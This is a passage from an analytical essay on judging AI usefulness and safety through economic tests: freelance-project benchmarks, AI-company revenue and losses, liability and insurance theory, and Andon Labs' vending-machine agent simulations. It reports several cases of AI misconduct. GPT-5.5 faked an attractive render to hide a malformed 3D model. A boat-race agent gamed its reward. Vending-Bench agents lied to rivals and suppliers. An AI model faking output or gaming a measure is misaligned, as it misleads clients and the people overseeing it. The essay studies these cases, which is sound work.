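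These budgets show why completing a project is different from completing it economically. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every attempt, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, well above the $633 that the average freelancer charged. The actual cost was lower because most runs stopped short of the limit. With the same limit, a model that succeeded 41.3% of the time would cost at most $363 per acceptable project. Counting projects can also overstate the usefulness of a system that succeeds mainly on small ones. In 2025 Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but they were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%.

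Human judges are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an AI agent. It tuned the agent to match human verdicts on older models, then applied it to newer ones. The agent passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.25%, and it gave Claude Opus 4.8 more than double its human score. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. A hasty judge might miss the flaws in one of GPT-5.5's submissions. The client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude, malformed model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture, so anyone who looked only at the picture would have thought the job was done well.

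### Why the two scores differ

GPT-5.2 won or tied on 71% of GDPval's tasks at its highest reasoning setting. It completed 2.5% of the projects in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* at the medium setting. The difference in settings can hardly explain a gap that large.

The type of work probably explains much of the difference. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks, which models deliver as text or ordinary office documents. RLI favours work that judges can inspect by eye or ear, so it includes a lot of animation, 3D design and music. In these tasks, an agent has to look at or listen to its output to find mistakes. The agents also worked on Linux computers, which can't run some standard professional programs such as Photoshop, so they had to use free substitutes.

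GDPval and RLI also define success differently. A GDPval grader chooses the better of two pieces of work, both of which may have flaws. An RLI judge decides whether a client would accept the whole job, so one missing file can cause a project to fail. Suppose a project has ten parts and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The agent will get the whole project right about 35% of the time. If it improves to 95% on each part, that rises to about 60%. This helps explain how RLI scores can rise sharply after a modest improvement in the underlying skills.

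Brand and Burnham also thought RLI was harder because its projects were longer, but the evidence is mixed. Models did worse on longer GDPval tasks, but the Center for AI Safety later found that success on RLI didn't fall with the hours a professional had needed, and if anything rose slightly. A third test, APEX-Agents, has tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law that take an expert about two hours. The best score in February was only 30%, but the test's designers had deliberately made the tasks hard for models and hidden the relevant documents among irrelevant ones.

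Ordinary jobs are messier than GDPval or RLI. Both tests give the model everything it needs at once, and neither requires it to question a client, work with colleagues or learn how a particular firm does things. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. In Epoch AI's trials on its own staff's work, models had to find the context themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. Partial marks help measure progress, but an employer may not be able to use work that is only partly right.

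RLI consists of a fixed set of 240 old projects, but the work that clients commission keeps changing, so a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI could take over 41.3% of remote jobs. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting as AI use grew and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work. An agent might eventually complete all 240 projects after clients had started to commission other kinds of work.

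### Revenue, margins and losses

Revenue avoids the problem of choosing representative tasks, because customers choose their own. OpenAI's growth of around 50% in one quarter is good evidence that many people find its products worth paying for. Profit is harder to interpret. The table shows the earlier estimates by Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho and the results that Landymore and Nolan reported, along with the costs included in each figure.

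| Company and period | Result | Costs counted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 period | About 30% of revenue left | Computing |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 period | Roughly break-even | Computing, staff and marketing |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | Loss of more than $10.9 billion | All operating costs, including research |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Adjusted profit of 15% | Operating costs, minus those that the adjusted figure leaves out |
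| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Loss of $567 million | All operating costs, including research |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Loss of $23.3 billion | Operating costs and items outside operations, such as interest and tax |

The 30% margin comes closest to what Huang seems to mean by a profitable token. The overall losses depend largely on how much a company is investing in its next models, so they are a weak measure of how useful the current ones are. If OpenAI had stopped all research during the GPT-5 period, it would have roughly broken even, with no immediate change to the product its customers used. Most of Anthropic's $23.3 billion loss arose outside its operations and has even less to do with how useful Claude is.

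Revenue can greatly understate usefulness because buyers can pay far less for work than it is worth to them. GPT-5's attempt at a GDPval task cost about 76 cents. When the attempt was as good as the expert's, the employer got $361 worth of work, before the cost of checking it, and OpenAI received less than a dollar in revenue. If competition drove prices down further, revenue would understate the value of the same work even more.

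Revenue can also overstate usefulness. AI companies generally charge for tokens whether or not the work succeeds, so five failed attempts bring in more money than a single success. Huang told investors on Nvidia's August 2026 call that an agent probably needs 15 to 100 times as much computing as a person using a model directly. Some of that extra computing lets agents do harder jobs, but the number of tokens sold doesn't show how much of it was useful and how much was wasted.

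Customers may also be spending investors' money. Kress said on the same call that venture capitalists had put more than $400 billion into AI in the first half of 2026, and that about 70% of such funding goes on computing, which would be about $280 billion. When a start-up spends investors' money on AI services, it adds to its supplier's revenue even if its own product never finds a buyer. The investors may be right, but for now that revenue reflects their expectations about usefulness more than anyone's experience of it.

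### Circular financing

Similar doubts apply to Nvidia's own sales. In circular financing, a supplier invests in its customers, who spend some of the money on the supplier's products. If Nvidia invested $10 billion in a lab that then bought $7 billion of its chips, Nvidia would record $7 billion in revenue before any user had paid to use the lab's AI. The sale would be real, but it would be weak evidence that anyone needed the AI, because Nvidia had supplied the money.

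Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs by August. Kress said Nvidia's partnerships with six investment firms are meant to raise over $500 billion of outside capital for AI infrastructure. Nvidia also agreed to support the credit of one lab, which she did not name, for nearly two gigawatts of computing.

Nvidia has also begun to guarantee revenue to companies that build data centres and rent out the computing. Lenders usually want an operator to have a long-term customer before they finance a building. Nvidia now promises a minimum income on part of the data centre's capacity, and in return takes a share of what the operator earns above that minimum. Suppose the guaranteed minimum is $60 million a year. If customers pay only $40 million, Nvidia makes up the missing $20 million. If they pay $100 million and Nvidia's share is a quarter, it receives $10 million. In the first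 case, the operator still reports $60 million in revenue, but a third of it comes from Nvidia, which sold it the chips.

Kress rejected the label of circular financing. She argued that the labs have proven technology and fast-growing demand, and struggle to borrow only because they are too young to have the credit record lenders want. She described the $50 billion as a small fraction of the cash Nvidia expected to generate over the same period, and said independent lenders still judge each data-centre project on its merits. She also considered the risk limited because Nvidia could move the chips to other customers if a lab failed. The labs that rely on Nvidia's balance sheet would account for roughly a quarter of its business in the following year. Huang's only regret was not investing more and sooner.

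This is a reasonable defence of the investments. Suppliers in many industries help customers with credit, and about three-quarters of the expected sales would not depend on Nvidia's help. The argument about moving the chips works if one lab fails while the rest of the industry thrives, but is much weaker if demand for AI falls everywhere at once, because the other customers would then have spare chips too. Payments from the people who use AI are better and more direct evidence of usefulness than Nvidia's sales, although cheap capital may let a lab charge those users less than the full cost of its service.

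### Ability and market conditions

The results of economic tests depend on prices, adoption and regulation as well as a system's ability. As in the earlier example of the imaginary company, a price cut can make a model's tokens unprofitable without changing the model.

Real price cuts are harder to interpret because companies often make them when they release a new model. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for the previous versions and $40 for the new ones. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models are also up to 30% faster and better at coding and reasoning. If Anthropic's revenue rose the following month, nobody could tell from the total how much of the increase was due to the lower price.

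Regulation also affects sales. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (July 2026), a Chinese news report, described how American export controls had interrupted the RLI trial of Claude Fable 5 after 218 of the 240 projects. The judges had accepted 16.1% of the completed projects. A government order could stop a company from selling a model and bring its revenue to zero without changing what the model can do.

Today's robots would score much higher on a test of ability than on a test based on cost. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that they can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. But they are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

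Economic definitions of AGI are supposed to describe what a system can do, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that they can't clearly settle whether current systems qualify without evidence that AI is replacing workers. This is a serious problem because replacement also depends on wages, laws and managers' habits. The paper cites a survey in which experts gave 2047 as the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 as the even-odds date for the full automation of labour. The survey predates the models of 2026, and the wording of the questions may explain some of the 69-year gap. Even so, the experts evidently didn't expect full automation to follow directly from the ability to do all work.

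Supporters of economic tests can reply that people care about AI mainly because of its effects on their lives. A robot that costs ten times a worker's wage is unlikely to take anyone's job, however well it stacks shelves. Prices, regulations and customers' preferences help determine AI's effects, so a measure that ignored them would give a poor picture of how AI is changing society. Customers also notice failures that benchmarks miss. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks tend to favour work that is easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models specifically to score well on them.

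Both arguments are right about different things, and ability and cost can be measured separately. Mazeika and colleagues do this with a second measure, "autoflation", the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of completing all the projects in RLI when the client always picks the cheapest acceptable option. Suppose freelancers charge $100, $200 and $700 for three projects. An AI agent fails the first, completes the second for $20 and the third for $900. Its automation rate is two out of three. The client would use it only for the second project, so the total bill falls from $1,000 to $820 and autoflation is 18%. If the price of using the agent halves, it becomes the cheaper choice for the third project too, and autoflation rises to 44%. The automation rate stays at two out of three because the agent is no more capable.

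### What economic tests are good for

Economic tests are most useful for economic decisions, where it matters little whether a system meets a definition of AGI. An employer considering an AI system should try it on the firm's own work, include the cost of checking its output, and give more weight to how often it succeeds than to the price per token. An investor needs to know the margin on serving customers as well as the overall loss, because a company that loses money on every token can't become profitable by growing.

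Governments preparing for changes in employment need earlier warning than growth figures give. A jump in RLI scores from 4% to 41% in nine months provides that warning, although it can't show how many freelancers will lose work or when. There is some evidence that a technology's abilities predict its economic effects. Anthropic found that over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell more in jobs more exposed to robots.

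Revenue works best as a check on claims made from benchmarks. If a model scores highly but customers stop paying for it, the benchmark probably doesn't measure something important. But repeat purchases are evidence of quality only to the extent that buyers can judge it. A client who received GPT-5.5's bathroom picture and never opened the 3D model might have paid in full and used it again.

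## Economic theory on when profit and safety agree

A client who pays for a bad bathroom design agreed to the purchase, but many of the people AI can harm never bought an AI product, and no company's accounts record their losses. Economists have worked out when a firm's profit reflects such losses. Their theory supports Schwartz's complaint about scams, but it also explains why profit and safety go together in many ordinary markets.

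### Private profit and social value

Private profit is a firm's revenue minus its own costs. Social value is all the benefits of an activity minus all its costs, including harm to others. For a single sale, let *p* be the price, *c* the cost of the resources used, *v* what the product is worth to the buyer and *h* the harm to everyone else. Then

profit = *p* − *c*

social value = *v* − *c* − *h*

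The price drops out of the second line because it only moves money from buyer to seller. Putting the two together gives

social value = profit + (*v* − *p*) − *h*

where the term in brackets is the buyer's gain. Suppose a service costs $6 to provide, sells for $10 and is worth $15 to the buyer. The seller gains $4 and the buyer $5, so the sale benefits society as long as it does less than $9 of harm to others. If it does $12 of harm, society loses $3 and the seller still makes $4. The free program that reads X-rays for rural clinics is the reverse case, since it loses money on every scan and is worth far more than it costs. Knowing whether profit is positive or negative therefore doesn't settle whether social value is.

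The harm *h* is an externality, one of many that AI produces. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled over 8,000 vehicles because of a possible brake fault. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, use this recall to show that a safety failure can injure pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people who bought the product. They expect the same of AI. When a court buys software to assess defendants before trial, a biased assessment hurts the defendant, who had no say in the purchase.

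Social value is also broader than safety. Most people think cars are worth having even though they are dangerous, so a product's profit could match its social value exactly without the product being safe. Comparing profit with social value still matters because a firm that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to reduce it.

### A profitable scam

The figures in this example and the next two are invented. A scammer buys $25 of tokens from an AI company, which spends $10 to serve them. The scammer spends another $475 on phone lines, fake websites and paid helpers, and takes $5,000 from victims.

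| | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| AI company | +$15 |
| Scammer | +$4,500 |
| Victims | −$5,000 |
| **Society** | **−$485** |

The $485 is the value of the resources the scheme used up, $10 of computing and $475 of everything else. It excludes the $5,000 that changed hands, because the scammer's gain is counted as offsetting the victims' loss. If a thief's gain is not counted as a benefit, the loss to society is $4,985. Neither figure includes the victims' distress or what other people spend on protecting themselves.

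The AI company earns the same $15 from an honest customer who buys $25 of tokens. Often nothing in the request distinguishes the two customers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a thief. Charging more wouldn't deter the scammer much, because tokens cost only half a percent of the takings. Doubling the price would reduce the scammer's gain from $4,500 to $4,475.

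Liability would have a much larger effect. If the company had to repay just 1% of what the victims lost, it would owe $50 and lose $35 on the sale. If it had to repay everything and couldn't tell its customers apart, it would break even when three in every 1,000 purchases of this size led to such a scam. Above that rate, it would have a strong reason to find out who its customers were. Real scams earn widely varying amounts, but the company's indifference doesn't depend on the amount.

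### A cheap replacement for a worker

Schwartz's second example in TechRadar was replacing staff with AI that is 30% as good at 10% of the price. Let *V* be the yearly value of what a worker produces and *C* the wage. The firm makes *V* − *C* from the worker and 0.3*V* − 0.1*C* from the AI, so replacement raises profit only if

0.3*V* − 0.1*C* > *V* − *C*, which simplifies to *V* < (9/7)*C*

Schwartz's swap raises profit only when the employer was making little from the worker. With a wage of $50,000, the worker's output would have to be worth less than about $64,300. If it is worth $60,000, the firm's profit rises from $10,000 to $13,000. If it is worth $80,000, profit falls from $30,000 to $19,000, so a sensible firm keeps the worker.

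An AI that is "30% as good" as a worker could do less work or worse work. If it does good work but only 30% as much, the firm can run four copies and get 120% of the output for 40% of the wage, which is a real gain in productivity. The example is troubling when the work is worse, as with a helpline that gives wrong answers, because running more copies doesn't make the answers right.

In the case of the worker whose output is worth $60,000, the firm gains $3,000 from the swap and the worker loses a $50,000 wage. If the worker never finds another job, society is $47,000 a year worse off, counting the extra free time as worth nothing. If the worker moves to a job that pays $50,000 and produces output worth the same amount, society gains $3,000, the same as the firm. Society breaks even if the new job is worth $47,000. The firm's profit is an accurate guide to social value only if the old wage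 matched what the worker could produce elsewhere. That may be roughly true in a large city with many employers, but it is much less likely in a town where one call centre is the main employer.

Acemoglu and Restrepo, two economists who study automation, call technologies with such small benefits "so-so". The usual argument that automation helps workers is that lower costs let firms expand and hire people for the tasks machines can't do, but this doesn't happen if the saving is small. Acemoglu told the World Economic Forum (2020) that so-so technologies lower a firm's costs a little, still displace workers and give the firm no reason to hire more people or raise pay. Self-checkout in supermarkets is an example. Customers do the scanning without pay, and the shop's accounts don't include their time.

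A firm tends to notice bad automation when it bears the losses itself. Acemoglu's example in MIT Sloan is Tesla's attempt to fully automate its California assembly plant, which led to delays and malfunctions. Elon Musk later admitted that these were the result of a mistake. The problems reduced Tesla's own production, whereas a supermarket loses nothing when shoppers spend longer at the till.

Using industry-level data, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of American employment over three decades to weaker creation of new tasks, slower productivity growth and faster displacement of workers, especially in manufacturing. A later research survey by Restrepo finds wide qualitative support for the displacement effect. This evidence makes it unsafe to assume that displaced workers quickly find equally valuable work, but it doesn't show how often AI will displace workers while raising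 productivity only slightly.

### A rare disaster

A third product earns $100 million a year and has a 1% chance each year of doing $20 billion of harm to outsiders. The expected harm is $200 million a year, twice what the product earns. Society would be better off without it unless customers gain at least $100 million a year beyond what they pay.

The firm, however, has only $1 billion in assets and can't pay more than that, whatever a court orders. It therefore expects to pay 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million a year, and to keep the other $90 million.

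A product with a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one (0.99^10), and about a 50% chance of going 69 years. Suppose an examiner starts with even odds that a product carries this danger, then watches it make money for ten years without an accident. A harmless product would be certain to produce that record, and a dangerous one would have a 90% chance of doing so, so the examiner should still put the chance of danger at about 47%.

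### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they do

Lawyers call people and firms "judgment proof" if they can't pay what a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects their behaviour. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident at that level of care, *L* the harm an accident would do and *y* the firm's assets. The best level of care for society is the one that minimizes

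*x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*

Under strict liability, a firm owes compensation for any harm it causes, however careful it was. If it simply wants the highest expected profit, it minimizes

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *y*

because *y* is the most it can lose. The further its assets fall below the possible harm, the less it spends on care, and a firm with almost nothing to lose spends nothing.

Suppose the firm in the disaster example could reduce the yearly risk from 1% to 0.1% by spending $50 million a year. This would spare outsiders $180 million a year in expected harm. It would also make the product worth having, because the $100 million in earnings would exceed the $50 million spent on care plus the remaining $20 million of expected harm. But the firm's own expected payments would fall by only $9 million, so it won't spend the money. The precaution would pay for itself only if the firm's assets exceeded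 about $5.6 billion.

A negligence rule makes the firm liable only if it failed to take proper care. Spending the $50 million on the precaution would then remove all of its expected liability instead of nine-tenths, and would be worth the money once the firm had $5 billion. Shavell shows that this advantage holds generally. The drawback is that a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to ask whether it should be in the business at all.

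That second decision goes wrong under strict liability too. Shavell describes an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because it could never be made to pay for them. In a model of individuals, Shavell (2005) likewise found that people engage in harmful activities too often when their assets are smaller than the harm they might do.

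A firm can also arrange to have little to lose. *Strategic judgment proofing* (2006) describes an entrepreneur who borrows from lenders with first claim on the firm's assets, which leaves less for accident victims if the firm goes bankrupt. It finds that these loans lead to more care than selling shares to outsiders would, but that the entrepreneur borrows more this way than is good for society.

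The more harm AI could do, the more these models apply to it. A large AI company can easily compensate someone for a wrong medical bill. A five-person start-up that builds its product on a rented model may be unable to pay for one serious lawsuit, and no company could pay for a pandemic. Askell and colleagues warn that a company may give too little weight to catastrophic risks if its losses are limited to what it can pay.

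### Hidden quality and Goodhart's law

Even when all the harm falls on customers, the market can reward safety only if customers can recognize it. For example, a careful developer might spend $3 more per customer on testing than a careless rival, and that testing might save each customer $8 in expected losses. If customers can see the difference, they will pay up to $8 extra and the careful developer earns more. If they can't, both products sell at the same price and the careless developer makes $3 more on each customer, so higher profit is a sign of less safety.

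Askell and colleagues think AI customers will often be unable to judge how safe a product is. Passengers can't inspect the software that flies an aeroplane, and neural networks are even harder to assess because specialists themselves struggle to explain a network's decisions. Customers could wait to see which products fail, but waiting exposes them and everyone else to those failures.

The delay can be profitable. If the customers of Schwartz's imaginary firm take a year to notice that the work is worse and keep paying $60,000 for it until then, the firm makes $55,000 from the AI that year, compared with $10,000 from the worker. Its profit drops to $13,000 only when they notice.

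Using profit as a safety test would make these problems worse because of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops working well once people use it as a goal. Narayanan and Kapoor mention an AI agent that was supposed to win a boat race and received points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle one area indefinitely, hitting the same targets, instead of finishing the race. The points had been a reasonable measure of progress until the agent began to treat them as the goal.

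Suppose a regulator cleared any AI company that made a profit. A company that lost $5 million a year and spent $20 million on safety testing could pass by cancelling the tests. It could also argue about which costs to count. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would have passed on its adjusted operating profit but failed on its net result.

Companies already pursue profit as hard as they can, which isn't true of most measures. Any connection between profit and safety has survived that pressure, so Goodhart's law is no reason to expect it to disappear completely. But if profit became a clearance test, companies would have another reason to cut the costs that outsiders can't see, because doing so would help them get permission to operate. They might also be tempted to give the profit target to an AI agent, which could find ways of making money that nobody intended.

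### The case that markets reward safety

Most companies make money by selling products that work, and a product that injures its buyers or loses their data does not work. Askell and colleagues argue that competition can weaken safety, but they first explain why it often doesn't. Customers who know a product is dangerous pay less for it or refuse to buy it. Failures damage the maker's reputation and can bring lawsuits and stricter rules. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years has good reason to consider these consequences. Its employees and investors may also care about what its products do to people, which nearly always strengthens the case for caution.

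The costs of office work suggest that buyers will pay a great deal for reliability. In the GDPval calculation, a modest rise in GPT-5's success rate saved an employer far more than halving the model's token price did. A developer competing for customers therefore has a much stronger reason to reduce mistakes than to reduce prices.

Narayanan and Kapoor extend this argument to human control of AI. They predict that companies will keep people in charge mainly because of market forces, since "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it ran red lights or stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off and have it redesigned. Organizations tend to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones, so an unreliable system should fail long before it controls anything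 important. Narayanan and Kapoor add that training models to avoid harmful or biased answers was instrumental in making them commercial products.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo reportedly had a strong safety culture, put its cars on the road cautiously and had the best safety results. Cruise moved faster, had worse results and was about to close when they wrote. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax, and the company had to sell it. Tesla had also been aggressive and faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, but the consequences for the company were still unclear. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped cause these commercial outcomes.

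Four companies are a small sample, and the market did not produce these results alone. Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor call the role of regulation "small but helpful", which seems to understate it, since a company can't put its cars on the road without a licence. Still, the regulators didn't have to specify how to build a safe car. The threat of revocation was enough to make safety commercially valuable, and companies then competed on it.

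A reliable model can also be unsafe when the customer means harm. A scammer, like an honest business, wants a model that follows instructions, writes convincingly and rarely makes mistakes, so the pressure to satisfy customers makes the model more useful to both.

### Liability and insurance

Insurance can bring outsiders' losses into a firm's accounts every year, before anyone is hurt. In the disaster example, a fair premium for full cover would be 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million a year. That is more than the product earns, so the firm would have to withdraw it. If the insurer could verify that the firm had spent $50 million on the precaution, the premium would fall to $20 million and the firm would make $30 million a year. That profit would equal the product's earnings after the full costs of care and harm, so insurance would make profit a good guide for this product.

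The firm wouldn't buy this cover voluntarily. It would pay for $20 billion of protection when it has only $1 billion to lose, so 95% of the premium would cover losses that it would otherwise leave to the victims. Shavell therefore considers making insurance compulsory, but finds that the value of doing so depends on what insurers can observe. An insurer can check whether a factory has sprinklers more easily than it can check how well a power company trains its operators. If the premium doesn't depend on training, a fully insured company has less reason to pay for it. To insure an AI company, an insurer would need to judge how well the company tests its models and how quickly it acts on the results.

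Insurers are currently far from doing this. Verisk, which supplies American insurers with standard policy wording, has written three optional exclusions for generative AI, dated January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a business's general liability policy. According to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the wording applies to any system that is trained on data and can create content such as text, images, audio, video or code. The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further with what it calls an absolute exclusion, for policies that protect directors, professionals and the trustees of funds. S&P Global reports that AIG, Berkley and Great American have asked regulators for permission to limit what they pay for claims arising from AI.

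It is still uncertain how many policies will contain such exclusions. The lawyer Alana McMullin, in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), expects insurers to adopt them rapidly, but thinks some will instead charge an additional premium for the risk. Testudo, a start-up whose head was interviewed by S&P Global, plans to do this. Older policies may already cover AI because they don't exclude it. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) gives the example of a logistics platform whose failure disrupts a supply chain, a loss that cyber or property insurance may cover.

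Insurers exclude risks that they can't price, and they have little data for pricing AI risks, so an exclusion is not evidence that AI is especially dangerous. In October 2026, John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, cited "very limited claim activity to date" and the need to understand how AI risks add up across many customers (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of a serious AI failure. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and set premiums to match. If all 1,000 firms rely on the same model, the insurer may receive no claims for decades and then 1,000 at once.

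Lawsuits involving AI are increasing quickly, but they mostly concern harms other than rare disasters. Insurance Journal cites a study by the broker Gallagher that found a 137% rise between 2024 and 2025. Patent claims made up 11.9% of the cases, copyright claims made up 11.2%, and 10.2% concerned matters such as privacy and misuse of personal data. A company that responds to this litigation will take more care over its training data, but that does little to prevent a rare disaster.

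The exclusions affect rich and poor companies differently. A company with large assets and no insurance has to pay for its own accidents, which may make it more careful than if it were covered by an insurer that couldn't observe its conduct. A thinly funded company can still lose only what it owns, no insurer has a reason to inspect it, and its victims may get nothing. Broad exclusions also create disputes about who pays. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, argues that AI is often one of several events that lead to an ordinary loss, and that insurers won't be able to separate it from the others.

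Shavell's other remedies also have drawbacks. A minimum asset requirement would keep out firms that can't pay for an accident, but also some that do more good than harm. In his example, a chemical plant has expected accident losses of about $100,000 and a small chance of losses in the millions. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners willing and able to pay the $100,000. Governments can instead regulate safety directly, if they know which precautions to demand. They can also make executives criminally liable, since the threat of prison still deters them when their company has no assets left to lose.

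### The conditions for profit to track safety

Profit should track safety when companies pay for the harm they do and customers can tell good products from bad ones. Companies also have to know their own risks, have enough money or insurance to cover the worst of them, and lose more by being careless than they gain by releasing products early. Each condition holds for only some uses of AI.

| Condition | A use where it mostly holds | A use where it mostly fails |
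|---|---|---|
| Customers bear the harm, or the company pays those who do | Bookkeeping software | Tools that scammers use |
| People notice failures and can trace them | Self-driving cars | Social media feeds |
| The company can pay for the worst case | A chatbot that handles small refunds | A model that can help make a pathogen |
| The company understands the risk | Common errors in routine tasks | New abilities that nobody has tested |
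| Carelessness costs more than delay | A settled market with loyal customers | A race to release a new kind of system |

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite social media as a case where market forces did not bring companies' revenue into line with the public good. The algorithms that choose what people see are a kind of AI, and critics blame them for many social ills. After a car crash, people can usually find out whether the car was at fault, and the maker's reputation suffers at once if it was. It is hard to say how much a social media feed contributed to a teenager's depression, and researchers still disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

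Companies may also misjudge their own products. According to Askell and colleagues, nobody can check every possible input to a large neural network, so an overconfident developer may release a dangerous system while believing it is safe. Such a developer will spend too little on precautions even if it expects to pay for every accident.

Competition can then push careful companies to skip safety tests. For example, two labs might be racing to release a product worth $100 million to whichever is first. If both test thoroughly, each has an even chance of winning and expects $50 million. If only one skips the tests, it has an 80% chance of winning but expects to lose $10 million to accidents, so it expects $70 million overall, while its careful rival expects $20 million. If both skip the tests, each has an even chance again and expects $40 million after accidents. Each lab does better by skipping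 the tests whatever the other does, because $70 million is more than $50 million and $40 million is more than $20 million. Both labs therefore skip the tests, and each expects $10 million less than if they had agreed to do them.

The result depends on a large reward for being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers often do better, because they can learn from the pioneer's mistakes and wait until the rules are clearer. Drug companies also gain a lot by being early, yet they don't usually compete by abandoning safety tests, most plausibly because regulation, lawsuits and customers have made unsafe drugs too expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar pattern in American steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants, where races to the bottom continued as long as others bore the costs of poor safety. In both accounts, the market rewards safety reliably only after something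 forces companies to pay for harm.

Such pressure also takes time to work. Askell and colleagues consider the possibility that one AI system could suddenly put its developer many years ahead of everyone else. Customers and courts would have little influence over such a company before it put its system to use. Narayanan and Kapoor think such sudden effects are unlikely, but concede that a careless company's eventual bankruptcy would be "little consolation" if the company had become powerful enough to bring down civilization with it.

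General-purpose models make profit still harder to interpret, because the same model may serve bookkeepers, courts and scammers. If 99% of a company's revenue from the model comes from customers who would leave after a serious mistake, the company has a strong incentive to make the model reliable for them, and its profit will mostly reflect how well it does so. The most harmful use could be in the remaining 1% and barely affect total revenue.

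## Experiments with AI agents told to make money

People can rarely tell from a company's accounts how much of its profit came from cheating rather than good work. Researchers can find out in a simulated business, where they can read every email and trace every payment. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, has had more than 60 models each run one. It tells each agent to make as much money as possible, then looks at how the agent did it. Some of the worst-behaved models earned a lot, and others earned little. In late September 2026 the highest earner was GPT-6 Astra, which Andon Labs never found lying.

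### One vending machine, $500 and a simulated year

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco. It searches for wholesalers, bargains with them by email, moves goods from storage to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The agent owes $2 a day for the machine's location and is eliminated if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Under its instructions, the agent's main goal is profit, and after a year it will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance.

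Some suppliers in the simulation quote absurd prices or change the terms after a deal, and reliable ones can go bankrupt. Customers may write at any time to demand a refund. An agent therefore has many chances to cheat others and often risks being cheated itself.

The published score is usually the average of five runs, because the same model can do well in one run and badly in the next. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) described the original version of the test, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. Every model also had runs that failed after it misread a delivery date or forgot an order. Newer models are more consistent, but their results still vary. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, plus or minus $2,094, so its $245 lead over Claude Opus 4.7 means very little. All of the models earn far less than they could. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a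 good human strategy would make about $63,000, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's average.

Petersson also gave a safety reason for the test. In many imagined disasters, a dangerous AI first has to acquire money, so it is worth knowing which models can. A high score is therefore a reason to examine a model more closely rather than evidence that it is safe.

In the Arena version, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but each is scored on its own balance. TechFeed, a Japanese news site, reports that the agents in a July 2026 round knew their rivals were AI systems but saw only human pseudonyms, so they couldn't tell which models they were facing. Agents could report rivals to the management, but according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), every report received the same automatic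 reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon", and no action followed.

A solo agent has no rivals to fix prices with, so a cartel can't raise its score. Some press reports have confused the solo test with the Arena. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in the solo test, but TechRepublic describes that figure as the result of a year of competition. In the July Arena round, Opus 5 made about $7,000 and came second to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made about $7,400. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made about $3,200.

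### Earnings and conduct

The table below compares solo earnings with what Andon Labs and press reports found in either version of the test. The newest results come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which defines lying fairly strictly. Because models often misremember prices, it counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

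| Model | Average solo balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
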